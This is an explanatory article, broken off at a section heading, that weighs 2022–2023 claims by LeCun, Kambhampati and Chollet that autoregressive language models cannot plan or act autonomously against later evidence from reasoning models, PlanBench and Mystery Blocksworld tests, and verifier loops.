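# Claims that autoregressive language models cannot plan or act autonomously: the arguments of 2022–2023 and the evidence since

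## What the critics said was impossible, and for which systems

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs famous, and within months people were crediting them with reasoning and planning. Several prominent researchers disagreed, arguing in 2022 and 2023 that these programs could not plan ahead, correct their own errors, handle kinds of tasks missing from their training, or act on their own for long.

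Three critics set the terms of the debate. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held that errors accumulate as a language model generates more text, and that the model has no internal picture of the world to plan with. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, held that the models recall plans rather than make them. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, held that having many skills is different from being able to acquire new ones. These claims are harder to judge now because developers have since changed the systems, and while some of the claims cover the changed systems, others may not.

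### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. In the book's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. If it picks "all", the model runs again on the longer text and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Repeating this step produces a sentence, an essay or a computer program. The process is called "autoregressive" because each token depends on all the text before it, including the tokens that the model has just produced.

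Training uses the same task. Developers have the model predict each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Much of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, called pretraining, because predicting text well requires knowledge. A model cannot reliably finish "The square root of 4 is" without some arithmetic, or say who wrote *A Room of One's Own* without some literary history. Further training on instructions paired with suitable responses then turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

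The critics focused on two features of this process. The model reads its earlier tokens as it writes and cannot delete any of them, so an early mistake remains in its input for the rest of the text. The amount of computation behind each token also does not depend on how hard the question is. LeCun (2024), in slides for a talk at Harvard, listed the "constant number of computational steps between input and output" among the weaknesses of these models.

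*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose a language model is asked whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, and it answers with a single word, yes or no. No procedure can settle every such question in finite time. A program can eventually confirm any theorem that does follow, but it may run forever on one that does not. The language model takes the same time to answer in either case, so the paper concludes that it is not working the problem out.

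### What developers added

Wei, Wang and colleagues had already published one way around the fixed budget in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each showing the steps as well as the answer. One test question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only an answer. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. These written steps are called the chain of thought. The model does some computation for each token, so it does more computation on a problem when it writes out more steps.

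Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the success rate of the largest models that Wei and colleagues tested on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, while small models gained nothing. Prompting the models to print a row of dots in place of the reasoning steps worked about as well as having them answer directly, which suggests that extra computation alone did not explain the gain.

Kambhampati and colleagues knew of chain-of-thought prompting but did not think it made up for the models' failures. They say in a footnote that asking for a chain of thought changes the original prompt, and they report elsewhere that it did little to improve planning.

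In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely available reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before its answer. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI says that the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and tries another approach when one is not working. On the 2024 exams of the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI made these measurements itself and chose to hide the raw chains of thought from users.

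The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers gave an ordinary pretrained model hard questions whose answers a program could check, either against a known solution or by running the code the model had written. The model produced a chain of thought and an answer, the program scored the result, and training made outputs like the successful ones more likely. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version, R1-Zero, learned from these scores without any human-written examples of reasoning. Its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so the team added a stage of training on selected examples for the final model. The researchers report that the model's tendency to check and reconsider its own work "appeared to emerge" during training.

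The checking program was used only in training. When a user asks the finished model a question, no outside program inspects the reasoning, so a correct answer is the model's own. A reasoning model still generates one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, so it is an autoregressive language model in the literal sense. The critics and their opponents disagree about whether the old claims were meant to cover such models.

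The third addition is the harness, software outside the model that feeds it text, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results. In a programming task, for example, the model writes a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them and adds the error messages to the text. The model then runs on the longer text and writes a correction. This cycle repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the budget runs out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls this software "scaffolding" and uses "AI agent" for the combination of model and tools. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools when it came out. Systems that can use them have transformed software engineering since the autumn of 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Kambhampati told the magazine that one straightforward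 reason for their success is the ordinary software that guides and verifies what the model writes.

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) points out that, strictly speaking, a large language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities, and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. But people also call ChatGPT a large language model. "LLMs can't plan" might therefore refer to a model that answers at once, the same model with a prompt that asks for steps, a reasoning model, or any of these inside a harness. A result for one of them may not confirm or refute a claim about another.

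### The four abilities in dispute

In Kambhampati's field, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting point to a given goal. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that may undo the conditions another action needs. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish planning from knowledge about planning. Anyone who has read enough about weddings can list what a wedding involves, but it takes a different skill to put the steps in an order where none undoes what a later one needs. Their claim is about this second skill, which has the advantage that a program can check the resulting plan when the rules are exact.

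Self-correction means finding and repairing one's own error without outside feedback. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati asked who certifies the final answer when a model improves its work over several rounds. He argued that if a person who knows the solution keeps saying "try again" until the model reaches it, the credit belongs to the person. A model that fixes its code after reading a failed test is doing something useful, but it is not self-correcting in this sense, because the test found the error.

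Unfamiliar tasks are the hardest of the four to identify, because a tester has to know what the model has already seen. Kambhampati compares the problem to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may have learned something about the first candidate they asked, but now they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions. Language models have read far more such lists than any candidate, so a right answer may come from memory, the ability to solve new kinds of problems (fluid intelligence), or a mixture of the two.

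Acting for hours without help depends on the other three abilities. The system has to keep track of a goal over hundreds of steps, notice errors and handle situations that nobody prepared it for. The critics mostly inferred this limit from limits in the other three. Kambhampati and colleagues called the rush to build agents concerning because "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". A model cannot act without a harness, so any claim about this ability is about the two together.

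### Three strengths of claim

Criticisms of language models can take three forms, from weakest to strongest. A snapshot claim is that the models of the day do not do something. A scaling claim adds that more data and larger models will not change this. An architecture claim is that no system with the same architecture can do it.

Kambhampati and colleagues open their 2024 paper by arguing that "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". This can be read in three ways, one of which is as a claim about the models of the time. On that reading, it rests on their tests, in which about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote could run without error and reach the goal. Only a fault in those tests could refute it, because a better model released in 2026 would not change GPT-4's results.

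A larger model that planned well with the same kind of training would refute the scaling reading. In support of that reading, they report that neither the choice of model, from GPT-3 up to GPT-4, nor extra training on planning problems made much difference. Kambhampati's account in his column of the previous year was slightly different. He wrote that accuracy had risen from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which reached 30% in one simple domain, and attributed the gain to better recall.

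The paper also supports the architecture reading when it argues that a system that takes constant time over each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Tests on GPT-4 could not establish that, and one clear counterexample would refute it. The argument is strongest against a model that has to answer at once, because a model that first writes ten thousand tokens does not spend constant time on each question, even though it spends constant time on each token. The words "by themselves" narrow the claim further by excluding a model that relies on an external verifier, a separate program that checks its answers, which is the arrangement Kambhampati and colleagues recommend.

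LeCun's statements also vary in strength. In October 2023, replying to a thread by Kambhampati (2023), he wrote that the limits on reasoning and planning "will not be fixed by making them bigger" or by more data, which is a claim about scaling. In the slides of March 2024, he wrote of accumulating errors, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)". This is a claim about architecture, though it leaves open what would count as a major redesign. Others were more guarded. Willison (2023) quotes the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard, who said that "current LLMs" failed at fairly simple problems that require backtracking unless their training had included something similar. The word "current" limits his claim to the models of that time.

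### The scoring rule

The rule for scoring is to take each claim in its author's words and at its date, and to apply it to the systems the author named. If the wording supports more than one strength, the score has to say which strength it is for, because a claim can hold as a snapshot and fail as a statement about architecture. The possible marks are:

- Held: the evidence since then agrees with the claim, for the systems it named and at the strength its author gave it.
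- Failed: a system that the claim covers has done what the claim ruled out.
- Held only for a narrower class of system: the claim is right about some of the systems its wording covers and wrong about others. It might be true, for example, of models that answer at once and false of reasoning models.
- Not yet testable: no available experiment can decide the matter.

Scoring each claim by its original wording can count against either side. A model that succeeds with the help of an external verifier does not refute a claim about models "by themselves". A critic who wrote about all autoregressive models in 2023 and later exempted reasoning models has narrowed the claim, but is still scored on the original wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, lists multi-day projects without supervision among the things that most experts agreed AI could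 not do. If a system later completes such a project, the list will be out of date, but that will not show it was wrong when written.

The last mark is mainly for claims about what goes on inside a model. In his 2023 column, Kambhampati said he was asking whether language models actually reason, not whether they could "fake reasoning" by giving correct answers from memory and patterns. Correct answers alone cannot settle this, so such a claim can be scored only where someone has devised a test on which recall and reasoning would give different results.

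## LeCun's case: errors accumulate, and there is no world model to plan with

LeCun gave two independent reasons for thinking that autoregressive language models could not plan. He argued that their errors build up as the text gets longer. He also argued that planning requires a system to predict the results of its own actions, and that learning to predict words does not teach it this.

### The arithmetic of long answers

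The argument about errors fits on one slide. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT that July, drew a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each new token takes the text along one branch. Let e be the probability that a token takes it out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if every token stays inside, so

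P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong (e = 0.001), an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, is correct about 37% of the time. At 10,000 tokens, about one answer in 22,000 is correct. For small e, this probability depends almost entirely on e multiplied by the number of tokens, n, so a model with a tenth of the error rate still has only a 37% chance of getting 10,000 tokens right. To get them right nine times out of ten, a model would need an error rate of about one in 95,000.

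LeCun concluded that these models "are doomed" without a major redesign, an exception he also made at Harvard the following March. PPC Land reported him still using the word in September 2025. The claim is about architecture because more training can reduce e, but any e above zero ruins a long enough answer.

The formula assumes that errors are independent from one token to the next, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. Without that assumption, the results can be very different. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its questions and two errors per thousand tokens on the other half. Its average error rate is still one in a thousand, but it gets 57% of its 1,000-token answers right and 50% of its 10,000-token answers, where the formula gives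 almost none. Whether this model fails depends mostly on the kind of question and much less on the length of the answer.

The other assumption is that a model cannot recover from an error. In a tree, a branch that has left the correct part never rejoins it. But a text can contain a wrong step, then a retraction, then the right answer, and whether such a text counts as correct depends on how one draws the tree. Finding out how often models recover like this takes experiments, and LeCun's slide includes none.

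LeCun told Fridman that developers can partly fix this by collecting answers to the questions people usually ask and training the model further on them. Because people ask similar things, he guessed that this might cover 80% of questions, which still left an enormous set of other prompts. With this fix, his argument depends less on the formula, since e is small for familiar questions and large for unfamiliar ones. The remaining claim is about unfamiliar questions and is close to what Kambhampati and Chollet were saying.

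### Planning by imagining the results

LeCun had already published his alternative in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), five months before ChatGPT came out. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast makes the car skid. He argued that the teenager can foresee the skid because people and many animals have an internal world model, which predicts what will happen next and what effects their own actions will have. He wrote that almost none of the ideas in the paper were new, and that his contribution was to put them together.

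The proposed system plans by trying out actions on its world model before it tries them in the world. Take a robot that has to move a bottle to the left side of a table, an example LeCun used with Fridman. The episode runs like this:

1. A perception module turns the camera image into a description of the current state, s[0].
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T], such as gripping the bottle, lifting it and moving it left.
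3. The world model predicts the state after each action from the state before it: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The robot has not moved yet.
4. A cost module gives every predicted state a number, which is high for bad states, and adds the numbers up. A sequence in which the bottle falls over has a high total.
5. The actor changes the sequence to bring the total down, and the system repeats the prediction and the scoring until it settles on a sequence with a low cost.
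6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, then looks again and plans afresh.

The system also stores the states and their costs, so that it can later learn to estimate costs without simulating everything. Engineers call this kind of procedure model-predictive control and have used it to plan rocket trajectories since the early 1960s. They wrote the equations of motion by hand, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn its world model, mostly by watching. Dawid and LeCun's lecture notes on the proposal, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), contrast this approach with reinforcement learning, where a system usually has to take an action to learn its cost.

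By 2023 LeCun was calling the design "objective-driven AI". The objective is a cost function that the system minimizes, and he added fixed "guardrail" cost functions for states it must avoid whatever its task. He thought this would make the system controllable as well as capable.

LeCun's example of what is missing is a trip from his New York office to Paris. Nobody can plan it as a series of muscle movements, because too much depends on things like traffic and the wait for a taxi. People instead plan at several levels, each of which sets the goal for the one below. To get to Paris, they need to get to the airport and catch a plane. To get to the airport, they need to find a taxi, which begins with standing up from a chair. LeCun told Fridman that nobody knew how to train a system to learn these levels for itself.

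### Why he thought a language model could not do this

The planning procedure repeats a loop more times for harder problems, whereas a language model does the same fixed amount of computation for every token. Dawid and LeCun say that most machine-learning systems of the time use a fixed amount of computation, and they conclude directly from this, "They cannot reason or plan." A language model also doesn't score a whole answer before it starts writing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun compares the model to a distracted person who answers an easy question without thinking.

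His own design includes a distracted mode of this kind. In this mode, which the position paper calls Mode-1, a policy module goes straight from the current state to an action without using the world model or the cost module. Planning is Mode-2. Because planning takes a lot of computation, the system can train its Mode-1 module to copy the actions that planning found, and then perform the skill without planning. According to one set of notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*, LeCun put language models in the unreflective category in a May 2023 talk at Northeastern University.

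LeCun told Fridman that a language model could plan the Paris trip "if you train it for it", down to the level of detail that words can describe. He did not think it could plan for situations unlike any in its training. His claim is therefore harder to refute than "LLMs can't plan", because a good plan from a language model does not by itself count against it. A fair test needs problems that are new to the model.

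The argument from computation has the same weak point as Kambhampati's. The limit applies only to each token, so a model can do more computation by writing a long chain of thought. LeCun's MIT slides state the limit in two ways, early on as a constant number of steps "between input and output" and near the end as a fixed amount of computation per token. A model with a long chain of thought could in principle run the loop in its own text by proposing an action, writing down the expected result, comparing it with the goal and trying another. To rule that out, LeCun needs his other premise, that a model trained on text predicts the results of actions too poorly for the loop to work. The notes on the Northeastern talk suggest that adding a planner or a chain of thought could solve the problem, but do not make clear whether LeCun said so.

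The MIT slides also give some idea of what he meant by a major redesign. In his plan for a dialogue system, the machine first computes a numerical representation of its whole answer, adjusting it until its cost functions have low values. An autoregressive language model then turns that representation into words. The redesigned system therefore still produces text one token at a time, and the formula applies to this last stage too, unless the planned answer keeps the model from straying. LeCun objected to using the language model to determine what to say.

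LeCun cited a 2022 benchmark paper from Kambhampati's group as evidence that the models of the day planned badly. Elsewhere in the slides he listed things the models were "not good for", including mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators. These claims describe only the models of that time, since he attached no argument that the weaknesses would last.

### More data, and the wrong kind of data

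LeCun's view of scaling hardened over time. In a statement reproduced in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (2022), he wrote that scaling up helps and is necessary, but that some fundamental concepts are still missing and nobody knows how many. He was answering Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind researcher who believed scale was all that remained. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* quotes LeCun: "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how."

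In that statement, and again in the MIT slides, he said that scaling would not lead to human-level AI. That could be true even if models became much better at planning. In October 2023 he posted that bigger models and more data would not fix the limits on reasoning and planning, which is a bolder claim and easier to test.

LeCun supported his case by comparing text with sight. In the Harvard slides, he estimated that a language model trains on about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and, at 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 10^15 bytes, 50 times as much as the model. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks these figures and finds an estimate for the optic nerves that is ten times lower. On that estimate, the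 child has taken in about five times as much data as the model.

Byte counts are a poor measure of learning, however. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun agreed, but replied that a system that learns by filling in gaps depends on redundancy, and text has less of it than video. He thought a world model had to come from observation because text carries too little information to build one.

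The method behind language models does not transfer easily to video either. A model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same usefully for every possible next frame. LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what comes next and leaves out details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In the position paper he described designing and training world models as arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI "over the next decades". A year later, people could already use language models, but his planner was unfinished. His list of work in progress included training a version of JEPA that plans at several time scales on toy problems.

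This part of LeCun's case is mainly about the physical world. It gives a reason to expect trouble with loading a dishwasher or driving a car, his favorite examples, but much less reason to expect trouble with a planning problem whose rules fit on a page. He also told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though that reality could be simulated. He has since extended the argument to software agents. Brown University (2026) reports him saying in April 2026 that almost no agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions.

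### A forecast for March 2028

On 24 March 2023, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models. He was speaking at a public debate in New York, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, held by NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. He argued the "yes" side with the psychologist Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning, against the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan. He repeated the forecast in a talk at Northeastern two months later, and notes on that talk give it as "5 years from now, no one in their right mind will use them", followed by the prediction that better systems would replace them.

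LeCun's forecast is for March 2028. It is about what sensible people will choose to use, so the flaws he described won't make it come true unless somebody also builds something better by then. Reasoning models are autoregressive in the ordinary sense of the word, so the forecast will have failed if sensible people still rely on them then.

LeCun later qualified his 2023 prediction. At Davos in 2025, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025), he said that nobody would use autoregressive language models, "at least not as the central component of an AI system". This allows for his own dialogue design, in which an autoregressive model still writes out the answer, whereas the 2023 prediction implied that nobody would use that design either.

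## Kambhampati's case: language models retrieve plans and do not make them

LeCun argued from the design of language models and left most of the testing to others. Kambhampati made a similar argument about design, but he and his group also built a test. They gave language models planning problems whose answers a program can check, then gave them the same problems with the words changed.

### No sign of a search

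Most planning programs work by search. A planner considers an action, works out how it would change the world, considers another action from there, and backs up when it reaches a dead end. Harder problems have more dead ends and take longer. Kambhampati argued that a language model cannot search this way because it spends the same amount of time on each token. In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), the slides for a talk that April, he added that asking a model to "pause" changes nothing.

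Kambhampati attributes the plans a language model gets right to approximate retrieval rather than search. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) contrasts this with a database, which indexes its records and returns them exactly. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word. The result may be a plan that nobody has written before, but it is still a guess, because the model has not worked out whether the plan succeeds.

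Guesses of this kind can be very good. Kambhampati's example is 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list. Random puzzles almost always have a solution when there are few conditions per variable and almost never do when there are many, with a sharp change in between. A program trained on enough solved puzzles could therefore guess well just by comparing the number of conditions with the number of variables. Kambhampati thought a learner was more likely to find this shortcut than a method for solving the puzzle.

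He also pointed out that the web contains conclusions as well as the facts behind them, so a model that repeats a conclusion can appear to have worked it out. On his account, a model's success should depend on how familiar a problem looks and hardly at all on how difficult it is for a planner.

### Blocksworld, plain and disguised

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues published the first version of the test in June 2022, in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. They tried OpenAI's GPT-3 on Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research with a table, some colored blocks and one hand. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it.

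Three blocks are enough to make this tricky. Suppose C is on A, and B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If you begin by getting A onto B, you have to take A off again before you can move B onto C. If you begin by putting B on C, you bury A under both of them. The plan that works has to mix the two halves of the goal:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
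4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, and Kambhampati used it in his talk as an example of where language models failed. Solving it takes very little knowledge, but it is difficult because the steps interfere with each other. He uses "planning" to mean dealing with that interference.

The group expanded the test into *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which has about 26,250 prompts. Its 600 Blocksworld problems use three to five blocks. Software generates each problem and describes it in English, along with the rules. After the model replies, another program translates the reply into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard notation for such problems, and a validator called VAL runs through the steps. A plan passes if the conditions for each step hold when that step is reached and the goal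 holds at the end. It does not have to be the shortest plan, and in one example GPT-4 passed with six steps where four would do. A reply that the software cannot read as a plan counts as wrong.

Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic as Blocksworld but renames the actions and conditions. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A block on the table has the property "planet", a block with nothing on it has "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". A block "craves" the block it sits on. The three-block problem now begins with object C craving object A, and its solution begins with feasting C from A, succumbing C and attacking B. A second version uses random strings of letters and digits instead of misleading words.

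The idea came from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who added disguised problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the planners worked in any domain. An ordinary planner uses only the rules it is given, so the original and disguised versions are the same problem to it. A system that relies on what people have written about blocks and hands gets much less help from that writing on the disguised version. If a model's score collapses when the names change, its original score depended largely on the names.

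### The scores of 2023

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported results for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The models were given either a zero-shot prompt, with only the rules and the problem, or a one-shot prompt, which added one solved example.

| Blocksworld version | Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
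| Plain | Zero-shot | 210 of 600 | 8 of 600 |
| Plain | One-shot | 206 of 600 | 37 of 600 |
| Mystery, misleading words | Zero-shot | 1 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| Mystery, misleading words | One-shot | 26 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| Mystery, random strings | Zero-shot | 0 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| Mystery, random strings | One-shot | 12 of 600 | 0 of 600 |

Without an example, GPT-4 solved 35% of the plain Blocksworld problems, and one in 600 when the wording was misleading. It did worse than in plain Blocksworld when tested on Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, solving 28 of 200 problems with an example and 15 without. Of 50 people given one plain Blocksworld problem each, 39 found a valid plan.

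Other results also looked more like retrieval than search. GPT-4 did not do noticeably better on problems with short solutions, which are easier to solve by search, although solution length varies little among problems with three to five blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues then marked its plans under looser rules, ignoring what each action requires and what it undoes. About 39% of the plans still missed the goal, which under those rules can happen only if a plan leaves out a move that the goal needs. That is a more basic mistake than getting the order wrong, so Kambhampati's view that language models know the steps but cannot fit them together overestimates GPT-4, at least on these problems.

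One PlanBench task also bears on LeCun's argument. The model gets a starting position and a sequence of legal actions, and has to describe the position that results. GPT-4 was right in 191 of 600 cases. A system that cannot reliably predict the effects of its actions has little basis for planning, even in a world with only four actions.

Later models did better on the plain problems but not on the disguised ones. Kambhampati and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, solved 356 of 600 plain problems zero-shot and none of the Mystery ones. That September, *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) listed results for ten ordinary language models, none of which solved more than 26 of 600 Mystery problems. This is the best evidence for the scaling version of his claim, because the models' large gains over those eighteen months did not carry over to the same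 problems in different words. Researchers still cite the group's work as evidence that language models are brittle planners, for example in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026).

### LLM-Modulo: the model guesses and a program checks

Kambhampati did not conclude that language models were useless for planning. A planner needs somebody to write down the actions and their effects, and language models have read about nearly everything people do. His group's proposal, which they call LLM-Modulo, combines that broad knowledge with a program that can tell a good plan from a bad one:

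1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Some check correctness, as VAL does. Others judge style or preferences, and a language model can do that job.
3. If a critic finds a fault, a controller puts the criticism into a new prompt. The criticism may say only "try again", or it may list everything wrong with the plan.
4. The model writes another plan, and the loop repeats until all the correctness critics accept one or the budget runs out.

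People help write the rules once per domain and clarify the goal once per problem. They stay out of the loop because their hints could guide the model to the answer. Kambhampati calls this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

Valmeekam and colleagues tried the loop on problems that GPT-4 had failed, 50 from each domain, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. GPT-4 found correct plans for 41 of the Blocksworld problems and 35 of the Logistics problems, after fewer than four rounds on average. It solved five of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. Kambhampati took this as further evidence of retrieval, since detailed feedback did not help much without the familiar words.

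The group's version for travel planning included critics that checked plans against constraints such as the user's budget. Within ten rounds, the success rate rose to about six times the baseline, but the baseline was very low. The best prompting method with GPT-3.5 had succeeded on that benchmark 0.7% of the time.

Kambhampati attributes the plans' correctness to the verifier. Any plan the loop produces has passed VAL, so it would be correct even if the model had guessed at random. The quality of the model's guesses determines whether the loop finds a correct plan and how soon. GPT-4 could not have replaced VAL, because the group's separate experiments found that it was no better at checking plans than at making them.

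VAL does not do all the planning in LLM-Modulo. One of Kambhampati's slides describes a solver as roughly a verifier plus search. VAL can reject a plan and point out its faults, but it does not propose the next one, so the search consists of the model's repeated guesses. Those guesses can shorten a planner's search. When the researchers gave GPT-4's Blocksworld plans to LPG, a conventional planner that repairs faulty plans, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. With GPT-4's Mystery plans, it needed slightly more steps than it did from nothing.

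LLM-Modulo is wasteful for Blocksworld. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planner can use orders of magnitude less computation on any problem it can handle. They meant LLM-Modulo for problems that do not fit a planner's notation, and compared it to NASA mission planning, where several specialists each check a plan and say whether they object.

### Objections to the test

Some readers thought the disguised problems were unfair because they were barely English. A rule like "Province object, Planet object, Harmony" is hard to follow for reasons unrelated to planning, and the random version, with action names like "xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr", is worse. People would struggle with these too, so a low score might mean only that the text was confusing.

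In response, Kambhampati's group gave five people a Mystery Blocksworld problem, paying $10 for taking part and another $15 for a correct plan. All five solved it. Kambhampati argued that people are capable of slow, careful reasoning but often need an incentive to use it. The result shows that the disguised problem is still solvable, but five people are too few to measure how much difficulty the disguise adds.

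People and GPT-4 also took the test under different conditions. The participants had a separate phase for writing their plans, whereas GPT-4's zero-shot prompt ended with the instruction "Just give the actions in the plan." Because GPT-4 can compute more only by writing more, it could not work through the problem before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues had also tried a prompt that asked for the full state of the blocks before and after every action. With that prompt, GPT-4 solved 214 of the plain problems, almost the same as before, and 54 of the Mystery ones, about twice as many as with an ordinary example but still only 9%.

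Kambhampati concluded that written reasoning helps when the example closely resembles the problem. In his slides, a model given two worked examples solved all 12 problems that involved stacking blocks in alphabetical order and 59 of 60 that involved taking a tower apart, with up to 15 blocks. He called this mimicry. His results are good evidence about prompting in 2023 and 2024, but they don't show what happens when developers train a model to write long chains of thought, as OpenAI did with o1.

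Kambhampati gave the *New York Times* a variant of the three-block problem that language models got wrong. The task was to build the same tower without moving C, which is impossible because A is underneath C. Readers who tried it found that Claude 3 Opus correctly called it impossible, even in his original wording. But the model's explanation was that B could not go on top of C unless C moved, which is false, so either side could have cited the example.

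Another objection is that the group understated the effect of training. GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 plain problems from a one-shot prompt and 122 after further training on 1,000 solved problems. That is a twentyfold improvement from a small amount of data, though Valmeekam and colleagues called the effect limited. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, also reported gains from training on optimal plans.

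In his column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati had accepted that more training might raise the scores, but argued that it would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. Taken strictly, this argument would let him dismiss any success by a language model, since everything a language model does comes from training. It is more reasonable as a demand that the skill carry over to problems unlike those in the training set. Mystery Blocksworld can test for that, provided nobody has trained the model on it.

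## Chollet's case: stored skill is not the ability to handle new tasks

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Chollet published a definition of intelligence and a set of puzzles. He intended every puzzle to be new to whoever attempted it, unlike the disguised familiar problem that Kambhampati later used to test language models. Chollet's later argument against language models rests on both the definition and the puzzles.

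### Skill and what it cost to acquire

The definition comes from Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Most tests of AI systems measure how well a system does a task, not how it got that good. Suppose one program learns to play a board game well after fifty games, and another needs fifty million to play equally well. A test of skill gives them the same score, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. ARC Prize, a competition he later co-founded, warns that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system can generalize.

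Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across some range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knows before it starts learning), its experience (the practice it gets) and the generalization difficulty of the tasks (how far they go beyond that preparation). An intelligent system masters tasks it could not have prepared for, with little built-in knowledge and little practice.

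This definition counts against language models because their experience includes a large part of everything people have written. Chollet thought that making them bigger would continue to increase their skill but not their ability to generalize. He said in 2024 that GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but "the same degree of generalization".

Others have questioned Chollet's definition of intelligence or stretched it. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that the intuitive idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in cost by more than a thousandfold, and cites this as support for his definition. The support is loose, because the cost of running a system is neither prior knowledge nor experience. The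 dispute over planning depends on whether language models can handle tasks unlike those in their training, not on what the word "intelligence" means.

### A store of small programs

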